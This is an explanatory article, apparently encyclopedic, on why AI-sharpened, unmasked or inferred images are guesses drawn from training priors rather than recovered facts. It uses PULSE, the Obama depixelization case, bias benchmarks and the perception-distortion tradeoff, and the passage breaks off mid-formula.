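# AI reconstructions mistaken for hidden facts: sharpened faces, removed masks and clothes, and guessed traits

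## What an AI reconstruction is and what it can recover

An AI reconstruction is an image that an AI system produces to represent something the input picture shows poorly or not at all, such as a face behind coarse pixels or a mouth under a mask. The system combines the information left in the input with patterns it learned from its training images. Realistic content that the input does not support is invented detail, which the technical literature usually calls hallucination. Some related systems guess a person's traits, such as age or sexual orientation, from a photograph instead of producing an image. This is called trait inference, and it also combines what the photograph shows with what was common in the training data.

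In September 2026, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted an AI-sharpened photograph on Facebook of an officer and three music-shop workers holding a bass guitar stolen more than three years earlier. The caption correctly called it a Fender worth $4,299, but the guitar in the picture carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Readers believed the logo, and one wrote, "That's a Squire only worth $600." The shop's manager confirmed that the bass was an American Fender, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), which draws on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ. When he asked about the picture, the police told him they had used AI because the original shot was "too blurry". They deleted the post, called the photograph "genuine", and said that a staff member had used AI "to enhance the focus", against police processes.

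The blur had removed the letters from the headstock, and the tool filled in new ones. The police have not named the tool, so nobody outside the police can say exactly why it wrote "Squier". A likely explanation is that Squier sells cheaper versions of Fender's designs, so a blurred headstock of that shape fits either brand.

### Why one input has many possible originals

The difficulty appears with as few as four pixels. In a greyscale picture, each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose a program shrinks a two-by-two block of pixels to one pixel by averaging, and the average is exactly 128, a middle grey. All four original pixels may have been 128, or the two on the left may have been 28 and the two on the right 228, which makes a sharp vertical edge. Raising one pixel and lowering another by the same amount leaves the average unchanged.

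There are 11,183,875 blocks of four pixels that average to exactly 128. This count starts with the 22,632,705 ways to split 512 among four pixels with no upper limit, subtracts 11,448,836 to remove the splits in which a pixel exceeds 255, and adds back the 6 that were subtracted twice. Knowing the average therefore rules out more than 99.7% of the 4.3 billion possible blocks, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining blocks was the original.

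Researchers use the same averaging to test super-resolution, the production of a larger, sharper image from a small or blurred one. In the medical-image experiments of *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* (2026), each pixel in the small image replaces a block of 16. *Conditional Diffusion Under Linear Constraints* (2026) shrinks images more, from 256 by 256 pixels to 32 by 32, leaving 1,024 pixels from which to reconstruct 65,536. A real camera also adds lens blur, noise and compression.

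If two different scenes produce the same input, nothing in the input can tell them apart. Qiu (2026) points out in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* that no amount of network depth or number of parameters changes this. The information needed to distinguish the scenes has to come from outside the input.

### Prior and posterior

For most AI systems, "somewhere else" is the training data. What a model expects before it sees the input is its prior. A model trained on millions of faces expects two eyes, a certain range of skin textures, and teeth of a certain size. Once the input arrives, it rules some possibilities out and leaves others standing, and the range of answers that remain possible, each with its probability, is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

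P(scene | input) = P(input | scene) × P(scene) / P(input)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of a scene given the input. P(scene) is the prior. P(input | scene) measures how well a scene accounts for the input, and P(input) only scales the result so the probabilities add up to one.

For the averaged block, each of the 11,183,875 candidates produces the value 128, so P(input | scene) is 1 for each of them and 0 for all other blocks. Any ranking among the candidates therefore comes from the prior alone. If flat grey blocks appeared in the training images 19 times as often as the edge of 28 and 228, then the flat block is also 19 times as probable as that edge in the posterior.

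*Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Super-Resolution under Gaussian Measurement Noise* (2025) describes a typical working system. Instead of storing a table of such probabilities, a diffusion model (an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step) learns the prior from clean, sharp images. The program then draws one sample from the posterior, which is one of the many images that fit.

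Running a reconstruction program several times on the same input shows which details it guessed. *Exact Posterior Score Estimation for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) shows four reconstructions of one input next to the true image. The only difference between the runs was the random noise the program started from. The four images agree on whatever the input recorded, but differ in skin texture, hair and background, and in what they show behind a box that hid part of an object.

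Such a spread is a useful warning, but agreement between samples is weaker evidence than it looks. If nearly all the basses in a training set were Squiers, a model could write "Squier" in all four samples. Qiu therefore proposes changing the prior as well as the random start. The evidence supports a feature that survives a change of prior and shifts predictably when the input shifts, while a feature that changes with the prior came from the prior. Qiu treats this as a matter of degree, and most features of a real reconstruction will fall in between.

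The word "hallucination" also has more than one meaning. Qiu does not object to plausible filling-in where the task calls for it, or to unsupported detail that is marked as uncertain. The objection is to systems that present such detail as factual recovery or confidently assert something that conflicts with the input. *Hallucination Score* (2025), from researchers at Samsung and the University of Waterloo, instead treats new texture as acceptable if a human observer would not notice it as out of place. That standard is sensible for the zoom on a phone camera but close to the opposite of what evidence requires, because invented detail misleads people when they don't notice it. The paper also reports that current super-resolution models can turn a face into someone else's and change text completely, and that altered text, which would include a logo on a headstock, often makes only a small difference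 when measured pixel by pixel.

### Three kinds of guess, and how to check them

How far anyone can trust or test a guess depends mostly on what the input still holds.

**A degraded signal.** In a pixelated or blurred picture, every part of the scene has left some trace, which limits what the reconstruction can be. It can be partially checked by blurring or shrinking it again and comparing the result with the input. A mismatch shows that the reconstruction is wrong, but a match shows little, since all 11,183,875 blocks would pass. PULSE, a face-sharpening program from 2020, searches for faces that pass this test. Qiu concludes that the check establishes compatibility with the observation but not whether the added detail is true. Settling that requires a sharper photograph or the thing itself. In Auckland, the thing itself was a bass in a shop, and a manager was able to identify it.

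A mask or a shirt blocks the light from whatever lies behind it, so no pixel in that region records what is there. A technique called inpainting fills the gap with plausible content, which must be inferred from surroundings such as the line of the cheek, the skin tone and the direction of the light. Over a whole picture, inpainting can still be an easier problem than enlarging a shrunken image. *Conditional Diffusion Under Linear Constraints* rates its eightfold super-resolution as much less determined than its inpainting, since shrinking strips fine detail from everywhere at once. But comparing the result with the input, a check that works on a blurred picture, reveals nothing about the covered patch, because putting the mask back over any invented mouth reproduces the input exactly. The only way to test the invented content is to compare it with a photograph of the same person uncovered.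 One may exist for a masked face, but for a body under clothes it is usually a picture that the person never agreed to have taken or shown.

Some traits are only loosely tied to appearance, so a photograph doesn't contain them, even in hidden form. A face at 17 and a face at 19 can look the same, and even a very good camera doesn't record a birthday. The photograph contains only cues that occur somewhat more often with one answer than with another. The prior is the base rate, meaning how common the trait is in the population being judged. Age is comparatively easy to check because a document gives the date of birth. No such document exists for sexual orientation, so researchers have to rely on what people report about themselves. In both cases, testing the system on many people gives an error rate for the group but doesn't show whether it was right about a particular person.

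### Why viewers take the result for a discovery

A photograph is usually sharper because someone stood closer, held the camera still or used a better lens, all of which record more of the scene. People therefore learn to treat sharpness as a sign of information, and in ordinary photography they are right. An AI reconstruction makes an image look sharper without recording any more of the scene.

Blur works as a warning, up to a point. *Simulated viewing distance impairs the confidence–accuracy relationship* used blurred photographs of faces to imitate seeing someone from far away. People's confidence remained a fair guide to their accuracy at moderate simulated distances, but became a weaker one at long distances. The study did not test AI sharpening. But if viewers use blur to judge how far to trust their own eyes, a tool that replaces a blurred face with a crisp one removes that cue when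 they most need it.

Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 people in the United States 40 headlines with pictures, half of them false headlines with AI-generated images. On scales from 0 to 10, each extra point for how realistic a picture seemed went with about 0.36 points more belief in a false headline, and each extra point for how strong it seemed as evidence went with 0.29 points more. The same people gave all the ratings, so these correlations may partly reflect people finding a picture more convincing because they believe the story. The images were also wholly synthetic, and a reconstruction of a real input is probably harder to doubt, since most of what it shows did happen.

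A picture can make people more likely to believe a claim even when it provides no evidence for it. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, the psychologist Eryn Newman and colleagues gave people trivia statements, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Some statements came with a photograph of their subject that had no bearing on whether the claim was true. People judged these statements true more often than those without a photograph. In *Misinformed by images*, Newman and Schwarz attribute such effects to fluency, meaning that a picture makes a claim easier to take in and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

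Presentation adds to the problem, because a tool that could have drawn thousands of different headstocks shows only one and doesn't indicate that others were possible. Knowing the scene at first hand doesn't protect people much either. In 2025 an officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs, as The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025) reports. The tool also altered the packaging of the evidence. People on Facebook noticed, but the department had not. "None of us caught it or realized it," it said in a statement that Police Magazine's *Maine Agency Apologizes for Using AI to Edit Evidence Photo* reproduces.

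The verbs used to describe AI reconstructions can also mislead, because they imply that the system recovered content it may have made up. To "enhance" the focus of a photograph suggests that the letters were already in it. "Reveal" implies that something hidden is now visible, as does "unmask", which was used in 2026 for AI pictures of a masked federal agent.

### When sharpening recovers real detail

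Sharpening can also recover real detail if it uses more evidence, such as several pictures of the same scene, rather than a stronger prior. If the camera moves by a fraction of a pixel between frames, each frame averages the scene over slightly different patches, and the differences between those averages contain detail that no single frame has.

*Multiscale Super Resolution without Image Priors* (Fu, Litterio and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover fine detail from coarse pixels without training images. Suppose three fine pixels in a row have the values 10, 50 and 30. A coarse pixel covering the first two records a sum of 60, and a larger one covering all three records 90. Subtracting 60 from 90 gives the third value, 30, which is calculated from measurements rather than guessed. Coarse pixels of a single size would not be enough, however often the camera moved, because different rows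 can produce the same measurements. For example, the rows 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 2, 0, 2 give the same sum for every neighbouring pair. A row needs two suitable pixel sizes, and a two-dimensional image needs three.

Their demonstration used coarse pixels 17, 18 and 19 times as wide as the fine ones, and the reconstruction recovered the fine structure visible in a reference photograph taken with the small pixels. Their scheme requires one exposure at every fine-pixel shift, which comes to 974 exposures for those three sizes, and the scene must stay still throughout.

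The same principle applies to ordinary video, though video offers much less. Qiu cites methods that use the natural tremor of a hand-held camera to collect complementary samples across a burst of frames. A fixed camera pointed at a parked car records nearly the same averages in every frame, so combining the frames reduces noise without adding much detail. Many systems combine multiple measurements with a learned prior. *Likelihood-Separable Diffusion Inference for Multi-Image MRI Super-Resolution* (2026), for example, merges several scans of one patient and uses a learned prior to fill in what the scans leave open. The output can contain measured and invented detail that look equally sharp, so Qiu asks researchers to report what the extra measurements contributed separately from what the prior did.

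## How a pixelated face becomes a sharp one

The face-sharpening program PULSE works from only one small picture, so its fine detail comes from the prior. Newer tools have surpassed it, but it is still the most instructive case because the Duke University team that released it in 2020 published the whole method, and other people then tried it on faces the team hadn't tested.

### Why older programs returned a blur

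Most earlier super-resolution programs learned from sharp pictures paired with shrunken copies. The program guessed the original from the copy, and training adjusted it to minimize the average squared difference between corresponding pixels in the guess and the original, which rewards blurry guesses.

Suppose a pixel at the edge of a strand of hair was either 28 or 228 in the original, with equal probability, and you can't tell which from the small picture. A program that guesses 28 is right half the time and wrong by 200 the other half, so its average squared error is 20,000. A program that guesses 128 is always wrong by 100, so its average squared error is 10,000. The program therefore scores better by choosing a grey that the original can't have contained. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in general, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average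 of all the realistic images that shrink to the input, weighted by their probability. Changing the network design doesn't remove the blur, because the blur comes from training the program to minimize squared error.

The blur's one advantage was that it appeared where the program's estimate was uncertain. *Hallucination Score* contrasts this blur with the output of newer generative programs, which can be sharp, detailed and completely wrong.

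### Searching for a face that shrinks back

Menon and colleagues' program searches the faces that an existing generator can produce for any sharp, realistic one that turns into the input when shrunk. It doesn't use the original photograph as a target.

That generator is StyleGAN, which researchers at the chip company Nvidia built in 2018 and trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 random numbers into a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel portrait of a person who doesn't exist. Small changes to the numbers change the face slightly. PULSE starts from a random list, generates the face, shrinks it to the size of the input and measures how much the two images differ. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference and generates the face again. The search runs for 100 rounds, which take about five seconds on one graphics processor.

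The measure of mismatch is the downscaling loss:

loss = ‖DS(face) − input‖ₚᵖ

DS is the shrinking operation. The bars and the two p's mean that the program takes the difference at every pixel, raises its size to the power p and adds up the results, so with p = 2 the loss is a sum of squared differences. In their tests, Menon and colleagues accepted a face if its loss was at most 0.001. The original photograph doesn't appear in the formula, so every face that shrinks exactly to the input gets a perfect score of zero, whoever it resembles.

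At its most extreme setting, PULSE turns a 16-by-16-pixel image into one of 1,024 by 1,024. Each input pixel then corresponds to a block of 4,096 output pixels (64 by 64) and constrains little more than the block's overall colour. Pores, eyelashes and stubble barely affect that colour, so the input contains almost no information about them. PULSE can also invent something larger to account for a few odd pixels. In one of the team's own examples, it added a messy patch to a person's hair to match two dark pixels in the input.

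The search needs one more restriction, because StyleGAN draws realistic faces only from lists that resemble the ones it received in training. Each of the 512 numbers in those lists came from a bell curve centred on zero, and the squares of the numbers average 1, so the squares in a list add up to about 512. If the list is treated as an arrow in 512 dimensions, its length is nearly always close to the square root of 512, or about 22.6. Almost all typical lists therefore lie near the surface of a sphere with that radius, and PULSE searches only on that surface. Penalising improbable numbers instead would pull the whole list towards zeros, because zero is the most probable value for each number, and a list of 512 near-zeros practically never occurs.

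This restriction was too tight, because a single list of 512 numbers often couldn't produce a face that matched the pixelated original when shrunk. StyleGAN passes 18 copies of the list to successive layers of its network. The final version of PULSE lets those copies differ, with a penalty that grows as they become less alike.

The program produces a different face when it starts from a different random point. According to Duke University's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020), it can create any number of lifelike faces from one blurred picture, each of which looks subtly like a different person.

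### High ratings, low accuracy

Menon and colleagues asked 40 people to rate the quality of face pictures from 1 to 5. The programs had enlarged the faces from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels, the limit for PULSE's competitors. The team also calculated PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), a standard measure that is higher when the pixels are closer to the original.

| Method | Average rating (1 to 5) | PSNR |
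|---|---|---|
| Repeating each input pixel | 1.01 | 21.78 |
| Bicubic enlargement, which blends neighbouring pixels smoothly | 1.34 | 23.40 |
| FSRNet, trained for pixel accuracy | 2.77 | 25.93 |
| FSRGAN, trained for accuracy and realism | 2.92 | 24.55 |
| PULSE | 3.60 | 22.01 |
| Real photographs | 3.74 | – |

PULSE's ratings came close to those of the real photographs, but its pixels were further from the originals than those of bicubic enlargement, which uses no training data. Its typical error was roughly 20 grey levels out of 255 (a PSNR of 22.01), against 17 for bicubic enlargement and 13 for FSRNet. At the full size of 1,024 by 1,024, PULSE's faces even scored better than the real photographs on NIQE, an automatic measure of naturalness (2.47 against 3.90, where lower is better).

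The team regards PSNR as meaningless for its purposes, because PULSE doesn't try to minimise pixel error. This is partly right. PSNR penalises any sharp guess, as the hair example shows, and a method that aims at realism will inevitably lose some accuracy. But the ratings don't measure likeness either. The raters scored how good a picture looked, so a perfect portrait of the wrong person would have received the top score.

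### The Obama image

Around the weekend of June 20, 2020, a tool called Face Depixelizer spread on Twitter. The programmer Denis Malimonov had built it on PULSE, and anyone could upload a picture. When somebody gave it a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama, it returned a sharp picture of a white man. Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reports that Robert Osazuwa Ness, a research engineer, ran PULSE on his own computer and saw the same problem. Pixelated pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out as white women.

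Ness thought the Obama picture spread so widely because people could still recognize Obama in the pixelated version and see that the tool had got his face wrong. With a pixelated stranger, viewers would have had nothing to compare the result with, and an equally wrong face would have drawn no comment.

Some coverage misdescribed the tool. Business Insider wrote that its purpose was to "accurately reconstruct a sharp and accurate image" of a face, but Malimonov told Vice that the network was only guessing how a person should look. Duke University had also warned in its press release that the system could not be used to identify people, but people could use Face Depixelizer without seeing that warning.

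The researchers first responded on GitHub, the site that hosts their code. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), they acknowledged that PULSE produced white faces much more often than faces of people of color, and wrote that it had probably inherited the bias from StyleGAN's training data. They then added a section on bias to the paper, along with a model card, a standard summary of what a model is for and where it fails. They also added a notice to the code page saying that *PULSE* "makes imaginary faces of people who do not exist". The media scholar Fabian Offert checked the page's edit history for Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution* and found that the team had added its fuller disclaimer only after the picture went viral.

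The model card describes the intended use of the face version as "purely as an art project", whereas the press release had suggested much broader uses for the same technique, in medicine, microscopy and satellite imaging. The card's claim that face recognition from blurry images is impossible is too strong. It is based on the fact that PULSE can produce many different faces that all shrink to the same input. That does mean nobody can recover one unique face from the pixels, but people may still be able to pick the right person from a limited set of known faces, as they did when they recognised Obama.

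### Was the cause the data or the search?

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to the picture by tweeting that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, objected that data is not the only source of bias. LeCun replied that he meant only that the bias in this work clearly came from the data, as The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020) recounts.

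The new section of the paper supports LeCun's view. Menon and colleagues cite a study of StyleGAN's output in which 72.6% of the faces were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. They also tested other explanations, but changing the radius of the sphere and starting the search from many different random points had no apparent effect.

In another test, the team took 100 faces per group from FairFace, a dataset with roughly balanced racial categories, and gave PULSE five attempts at each. It found a face that matched the pixelated image when shrunk for 79.2% of the Black faces, 83.4% of the white ones and 90.2% of the Latino or Hispanic ones. The team concluded that a failure to find any match was not the main cause. But the test didn't check whether the matching face was of the same race, so a program that turned every Black face into a white one could score 100%. Such matches are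 easy to find at 16 by 16 pixels, because a light-skinned face in dim light and a dark-skinned face in bright light can shrink to much the same colours.

The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search. He used the same StyleGAN model and the same pixelated Obama, but ran his own search from different random starting points and got more varied faces, including more non-white ones. This seems to conflict with the team's finding that new starting points made no difference, though Offert judged Klingemann's results only marginally better. Offert also pointed out that StyleGAN's training photographs are more diverse than PULSE's output would suggest. Two other researchers suspected mode collapse, a known fault in which a generator reproduces only part of the variety in its training data. If they were right, the problem came from how the generator learned rather than from the data or the search.

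Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that the team was negligent in not testing for this at all. According to the model card, the standard test set, CelebA HQ, consists of celebrity photographs, and almost 90% of the faces in it are white, which helps explain how the problem went unnoticed.

### Why the likeliest answer is always a dog

An experiment with animals separates data from algorithm more cleanly than the argument on Twitter did. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, consider a population of 80% dogs and 20% cats. Suppose the input is so coarse that even the most cat-like smear is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Bayes' rule then gives

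P(dog | smear) = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

So if 36 pictures shrink to this smear, 24 of them show dogs and 12 show cats. A program built to be right as often as possible will draw a dog all 36 times. It gets 24 right, the most any rule can, and turns all 12 cats into dogs. A less cat-like smear is even more likely to have come from a dog, so the program never draws a cat, even though cats are a fifth of the population. It would draw one only if a cat picture were more than four times as likely as a dog picture to produce the input.

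PULSE doesn't calculate these odds, but it behaved much the same way. Jalal and colleagues trained a newer version of StyleGAN on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then shrank 500 dog photographs and 125 cat photographs to 8 by 8 pixels. PULSE turned 101 of the 125 cats into dogs, about 80%, and 10 of the 500 dogs into cats, or 2%. When the team reversed the proportions in both training and testing, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and 1 of 500 cats into a dog.

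The reversal shows that the training data determines which animal appears more often in the reconstructions, but it doesn't explain the size of the effect. PULSE exaggerated the imbalance in the data. Cats made up 20% of both the training and test pictures, but only 34 of the 625 reconstructions, or about 5%.

### Drawing from the posterior instead

Jalal and colleagues propose posterior sampling, in which a program draws its answer at random from the posterior instead of looking for the best one. Given the smear above, such a program produces a dog with probability 2/3 and a cat with probability 1/3.

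In practice, the program can't list every possible image with its probability, so it uses a procedure known as Langevin dynamics. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the picture a little:

new picture = picture + γ × (direction in which the posterior rises fastest) + √(2γ) × random noise

γ is the step size, and the direction comes from the slope of the posterior's logarithm. One part of that slope pulls the picture towards what the training images looked like, and the other pulls it towards agreement with the input. Without the noise, the picture would climb to the nearest peak of the posterior and stay there. The noise keeps it moving, so over many steps it visits each kind of image about in proportion to that kind's posterior probability.

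With the 36 smears, posterior sampling turns, on average, a third of the 24 dogs into cats and two thirds of the 12 cats into dogs. That makes eight mistakes in each direction, so cats and dogs appear in the output in their true proportions. The program doesn't need a list of the groups for this to work. Jalal and colleagues prove that the balance holds however the population is divided, which matters for race, where people disagree about the categories.

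In the experiment with 80% dogs, posterior sampling turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats at 8 by 8 pixels. Because there were fewer cats, that was 56% of the cats but only 12% of the dogs. Jalal and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, since a minority will always have the higher error rate. A program can equalise the rates by giving the groups equal weight in the prior, but then somebody has to choose the groups. The team also proves that, unless the reconstructions are perfect, no program can equalise the rates for every possible grouping at once. For example, equal treatment of white and Asian people conflicts with equal treatment of white, South Asian and East Asian people when the input can't fully separate the two Asian groups.

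The balance comes with more mistakes. Posterior sampling made 129 on the 625 animals and PULSE made 111, because a program that sometimes picks the less likely answer will be wrong more often. The balance also depends on the prior being right. The team built its test sets to match the proportions in the training data, but a model trained on celebrities and used on a shop's customers has no such match.

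Each picture also remains a guess. If a photo of a cat shrinks to the smear, the program returns a cat one time in three. Jalal and colleagues mention that users who don't like a result can run the program again until they get one that represents them. That is reasonable for someone restoring their own portrait, but someone trying to find out who is in a picture would be choosing the answer in advance.

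The team also ran posterior sampling on the pixelated photo of Obama and judged that it preserved his features better than PULSE did. But the two methods used different face generators, so the sampling method alone may not explain the improvement. With the cats and dogs, both methods used the same generator.

### A test with balanced faces

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, ran a similar comparison on human faces. They first trained five methods on FairFace, whose roughly 87,000 training photographs are spread about evenly over seven racial categories. They then trained the same methods separately on a subset of about 20,000 photographs, more than 80% of them labelled white, as in common face datasets. Each method was given 1,400 faces at 16 by 16 pixels, 200 from each category, and a classifier judged the race of each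 reconstruction by its appearance. The table shows how often the classifier assigned the reconstruction to a different category from the original.

| Method | Trained on mostly white faces | Trained on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel, which maps the input straight to a StyleGAN face | 56% | 37% |
| The same method with training adjusted for fairness | 46% | 30% |
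| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM, a diffusion method | 68% | 36% |

Balanced data improved every method. DDRM had the most uneven error rates of the five when trained on mostly white faces, but was among the most even after balanced training. Posterior sampling hardly changed, but its pictures tended to be blurry. None of the five was fair by the team's statistical tests, even with balanced data.

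In another test, Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged all the faces in each category and shrank the averages to 4 by 4 pixels, which leaves almost no sign of race. An unbiased method should produce all seven categories about equally often from these images. After training on mostly white faces, the three methods that can produce different faces from the same image produced white faces almost every time. After balanced training, DDRM and posterior sampling came close to an even spread, except that Black faces remained rare. PULSE stopped producing white faces and returned almost only faces that the classifier labelled Southeast Asian or Latino. Its results were still narrow after balanced training, so its search has a bias of its own. LeCun's diagnosis, which was about PULSE, therefore fits DDRM better.

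These figures are rough because they depend on a classifier that is right only about 71% of the time on FairFace. The team kept only originals that the classifier had labelled correctly, but it can still misjudge a reconstruction. The balanced training set was also more than four times as large as the skewed one, so some of the improvement may come from having more pictures.

Later generators still have skewed priors. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) examined the faces that eight text-to-image models generate when prompted for a neutral expression. Over 80% of the faces were white in three of the models, and over 80% were aged 20 to 39 in six. *FLUID* (2025) reports that its tool for disguising people's identity, which uses a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces, sometimes gave infants adult features and shifted minority faces towards a stereotypically white look. The skew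 matters less when a clear photograph limits the prior. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found little or no gender or skin-tone bias in how well most models carried out most kinds of edit, but it found age bias in every model's over-editing, meaning changes beyond what the user asked for.

### Whether current tools enforce the check

Most recent super-resolution programs use diffusion models, which don't search among finished faces. Some, including DDRM, use the known shrinking operation during generation to steer the result towards a face that would shrink back to the input. Others give the network the small picture as a guide and rely on training, so the result isn't guaranteed to shrink back to that picture.

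*Trustworthy Image Super-Resolution via Generative Pseudoinverse* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2025) compared how well several programs pass this check when enlarging faces from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels. The score was the average squared difference between the input and the shrunken result, in hundred-thousandths. PULSE had the worst score, 161.1, even though it is designed to pass this check, probably because it can only choose among faces that its generator can draw. FSRGAN scored 33.8, and the diffusion programs SR3 and IDM scored between 2.1 and 2.7.

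Their own program does much better, with a mismatch as low as 0.06. It uses a reversible network to split a face into two parts, one corresponding to the shrunken picture and the other holding everything that shrinking throws away. A diffusion model then fills in only the second part, so the invented detail has almost no effect on the first. Floros and colleagues call this kind of consistency a necessary condition for trustworthiness, but it isn't sufficient. The researchers also shrank the pictures themselves, so they knew exactly how the shrinking worked. Nobody knows that about a typical still from a security camera, so a program that enforces consistency there has to rely on an estimate of how the picture was shrunk.

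With the image editors in chatbots, a user uploads a picture and asks in words for a sharper one. Tests show that the result may not match the original even roughly. *A Preliminary Study on GPT-Image Generation Model for Image Restoration* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o changed the proportions of pictures, had poor control over which objects appeared and where, and slightly scaled and cropped the scene. A picture with a different crop can't shrink back to the original pixels, so GPT-4o was clearly not enforcing the check.

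Google's Nano Banana Pro showed a similar weakness when Zuo, Deng and colleagues asked it to remove haze from photographs (*Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?*, 2025). It often turned overcast skies vivid blue. The sky is a large area and its colour was visible in the input, so the model was changing what the photograph showed rather than filling in what the haze had hidden. Zuo and colleagues consider the model better suited to creative work than to forensic restoration.

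*Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (Sun, Yin and Dong, 2026) tested 12 prompts on 35 damaged pictures and counted severe departures from the input, such as added objects or badly distorted shapes. Prompts that only asked for a better picture led to an average of 2 such cases each, compared with 0.5 for prompts that also told the model to preserve the original content or a person's identity. The instruction clearly helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. The count also leaves out subtler changes, and a slightly different nose would matter more for identifying someone than most of the errors it includes.

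Of the 12 prompts, the one whose results scored highest for visual quality had the lowest pixel accuracy. It asked for clear facial features and realistic skin tones but didn't mention staying true to the original. With a prompt that did, Nano Banana 2 was more accurate on small faces, pixel by pixel, than the four specialist programs in the comparison. But it was also most likely to add people or objects that weren't there when pictures had small faces, crowds or heavy damage, so a good average doesn't guarantee that any single picture is accurate.

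Sun and colleagues then asked 20 people to rate the results of all five programs for overall visual quality, and Nano Banana 2 came first. The raters rarely lowered a picture's score for changed colours, altered backgrounds or excessive texture. PULSE's raters had likewise given high scores to faces with poor pixel accuracy.

Researchers are now building tests that look directly for invented detail. *VHA* (2026) uses a model that answers questions about pictures. The model is given the same questions about specific content in the original and the reconstruction, and the test compares how strongly each picture supports the answer. This can catch a changed logo or a missing pair of glasses, but it needs the sharp original, which someone who has only a pixelated image of a face doesn't have.

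## Why a more realistic reconstruction is less certain

PULSE's faces looked almost as good as real photographs, but their pixels were further from the originals than those of a plain blurry enlargement. A better program can produce faces that are both more realistic and more accurate than PULSE's, but only up to a limit. Near that limit, any further gain in realism reduces accuracy.

### The perception-distortion tradeoff

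Researchers had seen this pattern in experiments before *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved that it was unavoidable. The paper defines distortion as the average difference between the reconstruction and the original, by any chosen measure. Perceptual quality depends only on how often the best possible observer could tell the program's outputs from real photographs, not on how closely they match the originals. It is perfect when that observer does no better than chance. A program could achieve this by ignoring the input and returning a random photograph, but its distortion would be very high.

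For the hair pixel that was either 28 or 228, the average was the most accurate guess but not a realistic one. A program that draws from the posterior returns each of the two real values half the time, which doubles the average squared error from 10,000 to 20,000. Blau and Michaeli prove that drawing from the posterior always produces exactly twice the minimum squared error, so perfect perceptual quality never requires more error than that.

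Picking the most likely picture doesn't avoid the problem. In one experiment, Blau and Michaeli added noise to a set of images with ten handwritten digits for every blank square. A program that chose the most probable original for each image returned more blanks as the noise increased. The blanks were all identical, so a blank was more probable than any particular drawing of a digit, even though most of the images were digits.

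Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 super-resolution programs that enlarged photographs fourfold. None produced results that were both very accurate and very natural-looking. The programs with the most natural-looking results had a typical pixel error nearly 1.4 times that of the most accurate ones, so their squared error was nearly double.

### What perfect realism costs

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, extended this result from distortion to uncertainty. They define the inherent uncertainty of a problem as the spread of the originals that remain possible once the input is known. It measures what the blurring or shrinking destroyed, so no program can reduce it without more evidence. If the damage can be undone exactly, it is zero. In their formula,

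inherent uncertainty = e^(2h/d) / (2πe)

where h is the entropy of the original given the input, a standard measure of how spread out the possibilities are, and d is the number of values in the image. The formula converts entropy to the scale of a variance. For a single number that follows a bell curve, the result is exactly the variance.

Their definition of perceptual quality is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's. For each input, it compares the range of pictures the program produces with the range of real images that could have led to that input. The difference between the two ranges is the perceptual gap, which is zero when realism is perfect.

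Cohen and colleagues prove that the uncertainty of a program's error is at least the inherent uncertainty multiplied by a factor that rises from 1 to 2 as the perceptual gap between reconstructions and real images closes. If the reconstructions are perfectly realistic, the error's uncertainty is therefore at least twice the inherent uncertainty.

The program has only the input to work from. So if its outputs vary exactly as the possible originals do, its output and the true image are like two independent draws from the posterior, the distribution of possible originals given the input. The error is the difference between those draws, so it includes the spread of both.

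### An example with one number

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a single number instead of a picture. The true value comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 1, and measuring it adds noise with the same variance. If the measurement is 1.2, the best estimate of the true value is 0.6, because on average half of the reading is noise. The inherent uncertainty is the variance of the true value around that estimate, which is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

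When the reading is 1.2, a program that always outputs 0.6 has an error variance of 0.5, the lowest possible. But the true values behind that reading vary from case to case, so to produce realistic outputs the program has to add a random deviation of its own. If that deviation also has a variance of 0.5, the outputs vary as much as the true values do, and the error variance rises to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

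Between these two extremes, the paper gives the minimum uncertainty for a perceptual gap P as

minimum = 0.5 × [1 + (P + 1 − √((P + 1)² − 1))²]

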